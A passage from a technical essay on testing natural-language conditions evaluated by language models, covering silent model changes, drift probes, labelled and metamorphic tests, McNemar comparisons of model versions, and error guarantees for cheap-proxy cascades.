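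In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on a task very close to a natural-language condition, deciding whether a text was toxic. The texts were 1,000 website comments and 174 GitHub discussions. They tried four prompts: a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a longer description of toxicity, and a short instruction with two examples. They treated every pair of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons across the prompts and the two sets of texts. Accuracy fell in 47 comparisons, and by more than five percentage points in 33 of them.

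On text-davinci-003, the longer description was the most accurate of the four prompts for website comments, at 93.8%. OpenAI then scheduled that model for retirement, which pushed its users towards gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, where the same prompt scored 73.3% and the prompt with examples scored 82.0%. A team that kept the longer description would have lost about 20 points, and switching to the prompt with examples would have recovered about nine of them. When the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March 2023 version to its June version, the short instruction fell from 76.7% to 67.1% on the comments, while the prompt with examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%.

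Another update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised accuracy on the comments by about 12 points on average and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by about 17. Ma and colleagues suspect a new training method. The results are consistent with the newer model calling fewer texts toxic. That would raise accuracy on the comments, of which only 41 of 1,000 were toxic, and lower it on the discussions, of which 74 of 174 were. Across all the updates, 90% of the newly wrong answers on GitHub discussions were about toxic ones, which also fits this explanation. A program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9% on the comments, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study.

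Overall, 10.9% of individual verdicts went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised accuracy, it nearly always made at least one correct verdict wrong. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the model gave the same answer all 20 times it was asked the question at a temperature of 0.7. Sending close cases to a person catches flips caused by rounding, but it would have missed most of these errors.

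These models are more than three years old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such a task. Since the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, it should be lower now for texts that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless. This reasoning doesn't apply to messages that the condition's wording leaves open, like the one about the crushed gift box, because they have no right answer and two excellent models can classify them differently.

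### Changes under the same name

A provider can also change a model's answers without changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in its serving systems in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Chishti and colleagues note that routing errors affected up to 16% of requests. Another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens, but only for some batch sizes. Because that step may lose the "yes" token altogether, such a bug can turn a "yes" with 99% probability into a "no", which ordinary rounding can't do. Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the decline users were reporting.

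To look for current examples, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. The models differed most clearly in the form of their output. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when Python was required, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next, which the researchers took as a possible sign of an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure.

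The evidence for a silent change is weak, because the researchers worked by hand in the chat interface, which shows no exact version identifier, and they acknowledge that some prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway. If a prompt yields passing code 90% of the time, it will pass one day and fail the next in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1). About two of 25 such prompts would be expected to do this even if nothing had changed. The study is therefore more useful for showing that silent changes are hard to recognise than for estimating how often they occur.

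### Detecting a change from outside

Asking the provider which model answered doesn't always work. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a customer reports asking Google's cloud service which model an alias pointed to and getting the alias back. The customer then sent the same seven prompts to the alias and to two named models at temperature zero. Five of the alias's answers exactly matched those of one model and four matched those of the other, so the customer concluded that the alias was a third model. That doesn't follow, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, especially when the answer is long. The customer could have measured this variation by running one of the named models twice on the same prompts.

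A shop can better detect a model change by saving the model's short verdicts on a fixed set of messages and sending the same messages again every day. Unlike the known-answer probes for outages, these probes need no correct answers, because the shop only checks whether the new verdicts match the saved ones. Suppose it has 100 probes and ordinary variation flips 1% of verdicts. An alarm that goes off at four flips will then give a false alarm about once every eight weeks. If an update flips another 4% of verdicts, the alarm has roughly a 74% chance of catching it. Repeating the same probes the next day adds little, because the new model will mostly flip the same messages again, but using 300 probes with an alarm at eight flips would raise the chance to about 98%.

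Borderline messages are more sensitive tests, but the model's answers to them vary from run to run, so the shop has to compare how often each answer occurs over many runs. Suppose the model used to answer "yes" to the message about the crushed gift box in 120 of 200 calls, and now does so in 90 of 200. The standard deviation of the difference from chance alone is about 5 percentage points, so a drop from 60% to 45% is about three standard deviations and worth investigating.

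When the provider returns token probabilities, a few calls can show the same thing. If "yes" has stayed between 58% and 62% on that message for weeks and is at 45% today, something has changed. The shop has to record the normal range first, because probabilities in the middle of the scale vary even when nothing has changed. Tracking probabilities can also reveal an update before any verdict flips, for example if every clear case drops from 99% to 93%.

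None of these methods identifies the cause. Chishti and colleagues list new weights, a changed safety policy, new serving software and randomness as explanations that look alike to a customer. Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. If a routing error were as bad as Anthropic's at its worst, 84 of 100 probes would go to healthy servers, and the other 16 might still get the right one-word answer.

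Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, call continuous testing of prompts the only reliable defence against silent decline. Such testing detects decline more than it prevents it, because the new model has already been judging customers' messages by the time a probe's answer changes. Daily probes leave the shop exposed for up to a day. Hourly probes reduce that to an hour but cost 24 times as much.

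### Pinning, and running the model in-house

Pinning gives the shop time to prepare. During the notice period, the shop can run the replacement alongside the old model, read the messages the two models answer differently, and adjust the wording and threshold before switching. To pin a model in BigQuery, the shop has to name it in the query and set the mode to `MAXIMIZE_QUALITY`, which sends every row to that model.

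But Soto Valero (2026) points out in *Your Model Is a Dependency* that pinning a model fixes its name, not the computation behind it. Anthropic's 2025 faults affected customers who had pinned their model, and a pin doesn't stop a vendor from revising its hidden prompt. Pinning also postpones changes without reducing them. A team that skips two versions and moves when the old model retires has to deal with all the differences at once, often with a 60-day deadline.

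Some customers can arrange to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's maker. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that training produced) of its retired models and hopes to make the models available again some day, but until then a refund program that relies on one of them can't use it.

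The more complete solution is to use an open-weight model, one whose maker lets anyone download the weights. The shop keeps the file, checks that it hasn't changed, and runs it on its own or rented machines, where no provider can retire it or send requests to a different model. The shop can also see every token's probability and use batch-invariant kernels, which hosted services rarely offer. Verdicts near the threshold also depend on the number format, the type of GPU and the serving software, so the shop has to keep those fixed too.

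For a small business, renting a GPU is hard to justify. At 2 dollars an hour, it would cost about 1,460 dollars a month, whether busy or idle. If a hosted call costs a tenth of a cent, the same money would buy 1.46 million calls. The refund program makes at most two calls per message, so the shop would need at least 730,000 messages a month to break even, before paying anyone to maintain the machine. That person would also have to install security updates for the serving software, and after each one the shop would have to check that the model's verdicts haven't changed.

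## Testing a condition and comparing two model versions

After changing a program, programmers usually rerun its unit tests, short checks that give a piece of code one input and compare the result with an expected value. Many teams also measure branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that ran at least once during testing. Two messages are enough to produce both outcomes of the shop's first condition:

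```
asks = "the customer is asking for a refund"
assert M("I want my money back", asks) == True
assert M("What time do you open?", asks) == False
```

Almost any model will pass this test, because both messages are easy. A condition that misjudges a third of real messages would probably pass too, and a few more easy messages would bring the whole program to 100% branch coverage.

Such tests work for `amount <= 50` because the comparison treats every amount the same way, so correct results at 50 and 51 are good evidence about 12 and 400. A model's verdict on one message is only weak evidence about its verdict on the next. The shop would have this difficulty even with a perfectly repeatable model, so varying answers to the same input, which Badagi and colleagues blame for the failure of conventional testing, are only part of the problem. Running without an error also does little to prove that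 a program is correct. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), 82% of the incorrect formal specifications that models wrote still ran without an error.

Unit tests remain useful for the code around the model. The shop can replace `M` with a stand-in that returns a chosen verdict, and check what the program does when the amount is over or under the limit and each of the two conditions is true, false or missing. These 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases run in milliseconds and would expose a program that pays claims during an outage. To measure the model's judgement, the shop needs real messages and people's verdicts on them.

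### Building the labelled set

The shop should draw messages at random from those the condition receives, over a period long enough to include a sale and a holiday. In the earlier example, the sensitivity of 95% was measured on only 100 refund requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 89% to 98%. Specificity was measured on 900 cases and is known to within about one percentage point.

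To narrow the interval for sensitivity, the shop has to label more refund requests. It can't collect them only from messages the model marked "true", because that would leave out the requests the model missed, and sensitivity on the new cases would be 100%.

The shop then adds borderline messages, such as the one about the crushed gift box, and messages that caused trouble in the past. Zhiyin Zhou recommends a frozen test suite that combines core tasks with previously observed failures in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026). These hard cases need their own score, because pooling them with the random messages would misstate the error rate on customers' messages. If the model gets 32 of 1,000 random messages wrong and 40 of 100 hard ones, the pooled error rate is 6.5%, while the rate on the random messages is 3.2%.

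Two people should label every message without seeing each other's answers or the model's. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 messages, the model's average agreement with them can't exceed 97%, because its answer on each of those 60 can match only one of them. A model that reaches 96.8% can barely improve until the shop decides what the condition means. A third person can settle the 60 cases, which makes a score of 100% possible in theory, but someone else might have settled them differently.

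Agreement of 94% is also less impressive than it sounds. If each labeller marked a random tenth of the messages as refund requests, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the part due to chance:

κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

Labellers also need a way to mark a message as open. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas. People then sorted a sample of the responses into five categories. Scoring every response as "agree" or "disagree" had overstated genuine endorsement by 38%, because hedged answers and refusals had to count as one or the other. A labelling form that offers only yes and no likewise forces labellers to choose one for an open message, such as one about a crushed box.

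Finally, the shop should hold back part of the labelled set and not look at it while improving the condition. Suppose someone tests 20 wordings on 500 messages, and each wording has a true accuracy of 96%. If their errors were unrelated, the best-scoring wording would appear about 1.6 percentage points better than it is. The wordings would share many errors, which reduces the effect, but the shop can find out by how much only by testing on fresh messages.

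### Tests that need no labels

Labelling is slow, so testers also use checks that compare verdicts with each other. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether it did. For the refund condition, three changes are natural:

- Rewrite "The mug came in two pieces. Can I send it back?" as "My mug arrived broken in half. May I return it?" The verdict should stay the same.
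- Change the condition to "the customer is not asking for a refund". The verdict should reverse.
- Add "I ordered it on a Tuesday" to the message. Nothing should change.

If the model answers "true" to both a condition and its exact opposite for the same message, we know one answer is wrong without anyone having to label the message.

The largest published trial is by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 such relations from 44 papers, implemented 36, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old, the strongest being GPT-4. The tasks were answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and naming the relation between two things in a text. On average, 18% of tests failed. These are some of the rates:

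| Change to the text | Expected answer | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| A random sentence added | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| A negation added | Different | 27% |

In the first row, the researchers changed nothing, but the answers still failed to match in 10% of tests, perhaps partly because they used a similarity score to judge whether two free-text answers meant the same thing. Most of the 11% for a random sentence may be the same background variation, although the mix of tasks differs slightly between the rows. A shop that runs these tests should therefore include unchanged messages and compare the other failure rates with the rate for those messages.

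A failed test doesn't always mean the model made an error. The researchers read 967 failures and found that only 62% were real errors. The most common problem was a change to the input that altered too much or too little, such as a simulated typing error that turned "capital" into "apitpul". *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) used a model to compare each reworded question with the original, and discarded 7.7% of the reworded questions because their meaning had changed. That filter was a yes-or-no question to a language model, so it was also a natural-language condition that could be wrong.

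*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter filter, which requires the original and the new version to imply each other. Checking only that the original implies the new version would miss rewrites that lose information. For example, "My mug is broken and I want my money back" implies "My mug is broken", but a customer who wrote only the second sentence hasn't asked for a refund.

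Negation is the hardest of the three. Elkins and Chun found that four small models endorsed an action 24% of the time when asked whether people should do it. When asked whether people should not do it, they gave answers that amounted to endorsing it 77% of the time. Commercial models were mostly steadier, though agreement between models fell from 73% to 59%. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed only 29% to 63% of their originally correct answers when a question was negated. Those questions were open-ended, so the figures don't transfer directly to yes-or-no verdicts.

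A model may also fail a negation test even though it read the message well. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compared models' verdicts with judgements that the researchers extracted from the models' internal numbers. It scored both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Negating the question or reversing the meaning of the answers lowered AUROC by 0.127 for the verdicts but only by 0.024 for the internal judgements. The models had mostly judged the input the same way and then expressed the result wrongly. This is a reason for the shop to avoid negated conditions in its program and negate the model's answer in code instead.

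The negated sentence also has to be true exactly when the original is false. If a message doesn't mention the item's state, the model can reasonably answer "false" to both "the item arrived damaged" and "the item did not arrive damaged". "The message does not report that the item arrived damaged" works better, provided the original condition is also about what the message reports.

These tests supplement labels but can't replace them, because a model can be wrong in the same way before and after the change. In Cho and colleagues' tests, about 37% of the original answers were wrong according to the datasets' labels, and the metamorphic tests caught only about a quarter of those. A failure is also hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failing test in ordinary software can be traced to a place in the code, while the cause here may lie in the model's training,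 which the shop can't change.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the condition makes no errors on 300 random messages. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

so the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, no errors in n cases puts the upper limit at about 3/n. A single error among the 300 would raise it to 1.6%. At 10,000 messages a month, an error rate of 1% means 100 wrong verdicts, and to show that the rate is below 0.1% the shop would need a clean result on about 3,000 messages.

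The limit is much looser for the rarer kind of case. If only 30 of the 300 messages are refund requests and the model recognises them all, it could still miss up to 9.5% of refund requests, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05.

Running the same messages again doesn't add test cases. If a model answers one message correctly ten times, that is evidence only about that message. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Yongxi Zhou ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and calculated that no number of repeats could narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by more than 23%. Two or three runs were enough to estimate how much the results varied between runs.

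### A second model as grader

Two people need weeks to produce three thousand labels, so many teams ask a stronger model for the expected answers. *MARO* (2026), in its review of research on models used as graders, lists biases toward whichever answer comes first, toward longer answers and toward the grader's own output. The first two matter less for a single yes-or-no verdict. The third matters when a team compares model versions, because a new version that also supplies the expected answers is graded against its own output and will look almost perfect.

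A more basic problem is that two models can make the same mistakes. When the only verdicts are true and false, two wrong verdicts agree, so the grader marks the error as correct. The error rate the team sees is the share of messages on which the two models disagree:

measured error = model's errors + grader's errors − 2 × errors they share

Suppose each model is wrong on 4% of messages:

| Messages both get wrong | Measured error rate | True error rate |
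|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (errors unrelated) | 7.7% | 4% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 4% (errors identical) | 0% | 4% |

The middle row is right only by luck, because the grader missed half of the model's errors and wrongly objected to an equal number of correct verdicts. The grader and the model are likely to make the same errors when a message is misleading or the condition is vague. Elkins and Chun saw this when they tried a model in place of their human coders. The model coded hedged and evasive responses as plain agreement or disagreement, which was the distortion they were trying to measure.

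A grader is still useful for choosing which messages people read. They can start with the disagreements, but they also need to read a random sample of the messages on which the two models agree. If 2% of the shared verdicts are wrong, reading 150 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Ordinary code should check the result wherever it can. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a test system that checks observable outcomes with fixed rules and uses a model only for qualities that rules can't capture.

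### Comparing two versions

The shop now wants to know whether a new model is worse than the old one, so it runs both on the same 500 labelled messages:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 462 | 18 |
| Old model wrong | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy has fallen from 96.0% to 93.4%. If the shop treats these results as coming from two separate samples of 500 messages, the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.07, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. At the customary 5% threshold, the shop would conclude that the drop is not statistically significant.

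That calculation ignores the fact that both models judged the same messages. The 462 that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong don't help to tell the models apart. The other 23 do. If the models were equally accurate, each of these changes would be as likely to be an improvement as a new error, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 18 tosses out of 23 landing on the same side is

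p = 2 × [C(23,18) + C(23,19) + … + C(23,23)] / 2²³ ≈ 0.011

where C(23,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 items from 23. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. A fall in accuracy that looked like possible bad luck turns out to be fairly strong evidence that the new model is worse.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tried the test on cases where they knew what result it should give. They ran a Llama model on about 25,000 questions, then reran the unchanged model with different serving software and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong, and the test correctly reported no decline. When they stored some of a larger model's intermediate results in a less precise format, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, and the test detected the drop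 (p = 0.025).

The test compares only accuracy, so a version can pass it while changing many verdicts. In the earlier comparison with 10 corrections and 9 new errors, p is 1, although nearly 4% of customers would get a different result. A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't show that the new model is as accurate as the old one. Here, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.9. If the shop can tolerate a loss of at most one point, it needs more data before it switches.

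How much more depends on how often the versions disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

N ≈ 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

where f is the flip rate and d the change in accuracy. With 4% of verdicts flipping, the shop needs about 780 messages to detect a change of two points and 3,100 to detect one point. Public rankings often fall short of this standard. Kotawala found that a benchmark of 12,032 questions was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its ten best models.

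People have to label only the messages whose verdicts changed, about 124 of the 3,100, and they do so without knowing which version gave which verdict. Finding out whether a new version is worse therefore takes much less labeling than finding out how good either version is.

Kübler and colleagues take the same idea further and recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions never flipped when they ran the model ten times with some randomness. The remaining questions accounted for 86% of the flips that one compressed version of the model produced. A shop could likewise build a small, sensitive test suite from borderline messages, but its score would not measure the error rate for ordinary customers.

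### Ten runs with nothing changed

Many teams skip all this and compare two overall scores, which can differ even when nothing has changed. In *LLM regression testing*, an October 1 post on the blog of the software company Verne, Arnob (2026) reported running a small Llama model ten times on the same 150 school maths problems, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a difference of seven problems.

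Ten runs make 45 pairs, and in 10 of those pairs the scores differed by at least three points. A team that treats a three-point drop as a regression could therefore have reported one when nothing had changed. A paired t-test on the individual problems, which relies on the same idea as McNemar's test, found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs. At temperature zero, the spread over five runs fell to a single problem.

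This result comes from a company blog and covers one small model, but academic work supports it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* reports 23 full runs of one unchanged set-up on 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. A model graded the results and wrote new grading criteria each time, so some of the variation came from the grader. A one-word verdict should vary less than the results of either test, which involved long answers or many steps.

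Arnob also calculated that a single run on 150 problems could reliably detect only a change of at least 8.15 points, and that five repeats would lower this to about 3.6. This is compatible with Yongxi Zhou's finding that repeats help little, because the two were answering different questions. Repeats average out the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed set of problems, so they help show whether the model has changed on that set, but they don't make the set more representative of next month's messages.

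### Deciding whether to release

A release rule lists the changes that require a test, the results that block a release, and what happens if a problem appears after release. Zhiyin Zhou would run the frozen suite whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt template or the documents supplied to the model change. Badagi and colleagues would also test after every code change. The refund program also needs a test whenever someone edits a threshold or an example. It needs tests at regular intervals too, because a provider can change something without notice.

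Zhou suggests that a minor edit to a prompt might require rerunning only part of the test suite. For a one-sentence condition, this saves very little, since running all of a 1,000-message suite costs one dollar at a tenth of a cent per call. Even a small edit can also push many verdicts in the same direction.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a much stricter rule for banks. When the model version behind an agent changes, the bank immediately suspends the agent and discards the old baseline. The agent returns only after it passes its tests again, and the bank may not waive this requirement for agents in the top two of three risk levels. A change to the prompt has the same effect, and for the riskiest agents the software compares the current prompt with the approved one before every run.

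Suspension is practical for the refund program because every message can go to staff for a day. It would be much harder for a program that handles a million messages a night. The rule also requires knowing that the version has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj would query the provider's service for the version every hour, but this would not reveal a fault in the serving software or a change made without changing the version name.

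The limit on each kind of error should depend on how much harm it does. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) separate failures whose harm can be measured in money, such as a refund paid by mistake, from those whose harm can't, such as severe medical harm. They multiply the probability of each failure in the first group by its cost and add up the results. For the second group they set a maximum probability, and savings elsewhere can't justify exceeding it.

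Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop 30 dollars and a needless referral to staff costs 4. Per 1,000 messages, the old version makes 2 wrong payments and 10 needless referrals, which cost 100 dollars. The new version makes 5 wrong payments and 3 needless referrals, which cost 162. The new version is the worse choice because its errors cost more, even though it makes a third fewer of them. If the shop also had a condition for messages that report an injury, it might set a hard limit of one miss per 1,000 such messages. To show that the condition meets this limit, the shop would need to test it on about 3,000 real injury reports without a miss. Few shops will ever have that many, so a person should probably read any message that might report an injury.

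Before the new version takes over, engineers can run both versions on live messages while the software acts only on the old version's verdicts. This is called shadow deployment. At 10,000 messages a month and a flip rate of 3.8%, staff would have about 90 changed verdicts to read each week. Unlike a labelled set from last spring, the trial includes whatever customers are writing about now.

The shop needs to be able to return to the old model if errors rise after the switch. It therefore has to keep the old model's name and the wording, threshold and examples used with it, because a condition tuned for one model may not suit another. Once the provider has retired the old model, the shop's only fallback is to send messages to the staff queue. Switching back also doesn't recover money already paid, which is a good reason to give the new version only a tenth of the messages at first.

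There is little evidence that such rules work. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations and that it sets no thresholds. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested theirs in a simulation of 17 invented agents that made no calls to a language model. The simulation shows that their software would suspend the agents it is designed to suspend, but it can't show that a bank would make fewer bad decisions. *RADE* is also a proposal. The individual parts are better supported, since McNemar's test and the 3/n limit are ordinary statistics, but no one has compared the errors of teams that use a full release rule with those of teams that don't.

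### What a passed test covers

An ordinary regression test checks particular inputs. If `amount <= 50` was true for 49.99 before an update, the test checks that it still is, and the programmer can rely on the result for every order of that amount. For a natural-language condition, the shop can instead test the error rate on messages like those it sampled. It can establish, with a known risk of being wrong, that this rate is below 1% or that a new model version hasn't raised it by more than one percentage point.

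No test of this kind can guarantee a correct verdict on the next customer's message. With an error rate of 1%, about 100 of next month's 10,000 messages will get a wrong verdict, and the test can't identify them in advance. The result also holds only while messages stay similar to those tested. If the shop starts selling houseplants, a suite built from complaints about mugs will still pass, but it won't cover messages about problems such as a fern with yellow leaves.

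## Statistical guarantees on a condition's error rate

If judging one refund message takes a model call that costs a tenth of a cent, a query over ten million stored messages would cost 10,000 dollars and might run for hours. Database researchers have therefore looked for ways to skip most of the calls, and some of their systems guarantee that doing so will rarely lower accuracy below a level the user chooses.

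### How a cascade saves calls

The usual shortcut is a cascade. A cheap model, known as the proxy, gives every row a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the condition is to be true. Software accepts the rows with high scores and rejects those with low scores. Only the rows in between go to the reference model, the strong and costly model whose verdicts the cascade tries to reproduce. If A(x) is the proxy's score for row x and M(x) is the reference model's verdict, then

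```
verdict(x) = true     if A(x) >= upper
             false    if A(x) <  lower
             M(x)     otherwise
```

Suppose a shop filters 10,000 messages. The proxy scores 1,000 above the upper threshold, 7,000 below the lower one and 2,000 between them. Only those 2,000 go to the reference model, so the shop avoids 80% of the reference calls. It saves less than 80% of the money because the proxy has to score all 10,000 messages. If the proxy costs a tenth as much per message, scoring costs as much as 1,000 reference calls, and the saving is 70%. Choosing the thresholds also takes some reference calls.

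The reference model judges the messages in the middle group itself, so the cascade's results there always match its answers. Suppose the reference model would reject 20 of the 1,000 accepted messages and accept 20 of the 7,000 rejected ones, and that it accepts 400 in the middle. The cascade then returns 1,400 messages. The reference model would also accept 1,400 in total, and 1,380 messages are on both lists, so precision and recall are both 98.6%. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026) explains that raising the upper threshold improves precision and lowering the lower one improves recall, but both changes widen the middle group and require more calls to the reference model.

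### What the guarantee promises

LOTUS is an open-source system for running natural-language conditions over tables. Its paper, *Semantic Operators* (2024), says that a correct shortcut must reach an accuracy target with a stated probability, measured against what the strong model would have returned on every row. For a cascade with a precision target and a recall target, that becomes

Pr(precision ≥ target and recall ≥ target) ≥ 1 − δ

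where δ is the error budget, often 5%. The probability comes from the random sample that the software uses to choose the thresholds. If the shop tuned a cascade on the same table many times with fresh samples, at most one run in twenty should produce thresholds that miss a target. The guarantee doesn't cover any single message. Even a run that meets both 95% targets may miss one matching message in twenty.

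Liskowski, who works at Snowflake, allows precision and recall a failure probability of δ each, so if δ is 5%, the chance of missing at least one target could be as high as 10%. A large query also runs on many machines, and in Snowflake's design each machine tunes its own thresholds. The bound on the whole query's failure probability is the sum of the machines' failure probabilities. With twenty machines at 5% each, that sum is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the sum at 5%, each machine has to aim for 0.25%.

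### Choosing thresholds without fooling oneself

To tune the lower threshold, the software samples random rows, has the reference model label them, and checks how many of the rows labeled true score above a candidate value. Suppose 59 sampled rows are labeled true and all 59 score above it. If recall at that threshold were below 95%, the probability of this result would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. The sample therefore gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%.

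This reasoning is valid for one threshold tested once, but software usually tries many thresholds and keeps the one that saves the most calls. If 50 thresholds all fall slightly short of the target and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if the tests are independent. In practice the tests share a sample, which lowers this chance, but it can still be far above 5%.

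Repeated testing causes the same problem. If software labels 100 rows, runs the test, then labels 100 more and tests again, a bad threshold has another chance to pass by luck each time. With an ordinary test, the probability that it eventually passes approaches 100% as sampling continues.

### An audit of four tuning methods

Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (November 2026), in *ACTIS*, tested whether published cascades meet their claimed error guarantees. They assembled 42 benchmarks, each combining a table, a condition and a proxy. Most used GPT-5.6-terra as the reference model and either the cheaper GPT-5.6-luna or a small Llama model as the proxy. The researchers ran each tuning method 1,000 times per setting and measured the share of runs that missed the target. They classed a guarantee as unsound if the whole 95% confidence interval for that share lay above the error budget.

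With a target of 95% and an error budget of 5%, the results were:

| Method | Benchmarks with an unsound guarantee | Median accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 90.5% | 60% | 19% |
| ScaleDoc | 64.3% | 94.5% | 9% |
| BARGAIN | 0% | | |
| ACTIS | 0% | | |

Accuracy here means the lower of precision and recall for LOTUS. For ScaleDoc it means F1, an average of the two that stays low if either is low, because ScaleDoc's guarantee covers F1. The worst shortfalls were 76 and 86 percentage points. ScaleDoc typically missed its target by very little but occasionally by a great deal, while LOTUS usually missed badly. Lower targets were easier to meet. At a 70% target, ScaleDoc's guarantee was unsound on 16.7% of the benchmarks and LOTUS's on 71.4%.

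The auditors also designed ACTIS, so they had a stake in the result. They rewrote LOTUS's tuning routine to make it fast enough for large tables, and the comparison depends on the rewrite behaving like the original. Their code and data are public, so readers can check this. They tested an unpublished version of BARGAIN that tunes two thresholds, which BARGAIN's developers added to their code in June 2026; the published method tunes only one. They didn't run Snowflake's method, SUPG-IT, and criticise it only from its description, mainly because it repeatedly applies confidence bounds as data arrives, though those bounds are valid for only one look at the data.

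### Why the guarantees failed

Marchant and colleagues found several likely causes in LOTUS, although they didn't test how much each contributed. One is its margin of safety, which depends on an estimated standard deviation:

σ = √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the share of "true" verdicts among the highest-scoring sampled rows. If all of them are true, μ is 1, σ is 0 and the margin vanishes. But ten rows in a row will all be true 35% of the time even when only 90% of such rows are true (0.9¹⁰). A short lucky streak can therefore set the upper threshold far too low.

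LOTUS also samples high-scoring rows more often, because matching rows are rare among the rest. To correct for this, an estimate should weight each sampled row by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a row ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. The released code leaves out these weights when it estimates precision.

ScaleDoc derives a safety margin mathematically, but neither its published algorithm nor its code subtracts it. The algorithm doesn't take δ, the allowed probability of failure, as an input, so a user who allows a 1% chance of failure gets the same thresholds as one who allows 10%.

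### Tests in a fixed order, valid at any time

ACTIS tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order. For the lower threshold, it starts with the lowest candidate, which rejects nothing and so has a recall of 100%, then moves up one step at a time and stops at the first failure. Recall can only fall as the threshold rises, so all the thresholds with too low a recall come after all the good ones. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test. That single test limits the probability of such an error, so trying 50 candidates needs no stricter test than trying one.

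ACTIS scans for the upper threshold in a similar way, from the top down. It gives each scan half of the 5% budget, then divides the precision half by 50, because the first scan could have chosen any of 50 lower thresholds. It can try 500 upper thresholds without dividing the budget further. The standard correction for multiple tests divides the budget by the number of tests, so testing all 25,000 pairs of thresholds would have left 0.0002% for each.

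For repeated looks, ACTIS uses anytime-valid tests, which keep their error rate no matter when sampling stops. One kind works like a series of bets. Start with one dollar and, for every row that the reference model calls true, stake half the money that the row scores above the threshold. At the fair odds for a recall of 95%, a hit multiplies the money by 1.026 and a miss halves it. If recall really is 95%, the money stays level on average:

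0.95 × 1.0263 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1

A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. If recall is below 95%, the odds are worse than fair, so if the money ever reaches twenty dollars, the software can accept the threshold with 95% confidence, however often it has checked the results. With this betting rule, reaching twenty dollars takes 116 hits without a miss, compared with the 59 needed for a test that checks the results only once.

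The default version of ACTIS replaces the bets with a faster test whose error rate is proven only in the limit of large samples. It adds three safeguards against chance runs of favorable results in small samples. When Marchant and colleagues switched these off, the failure rate rose as high as 23% on one benchmark, where the limit was 5%. The evidence that the default version stays within its limit on small samples is therefore largely experimental. A slower version, which uses the bets and samples every row with equal probability, is proven to stay within the limit for any sample size.

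### What a sound guarantee costs

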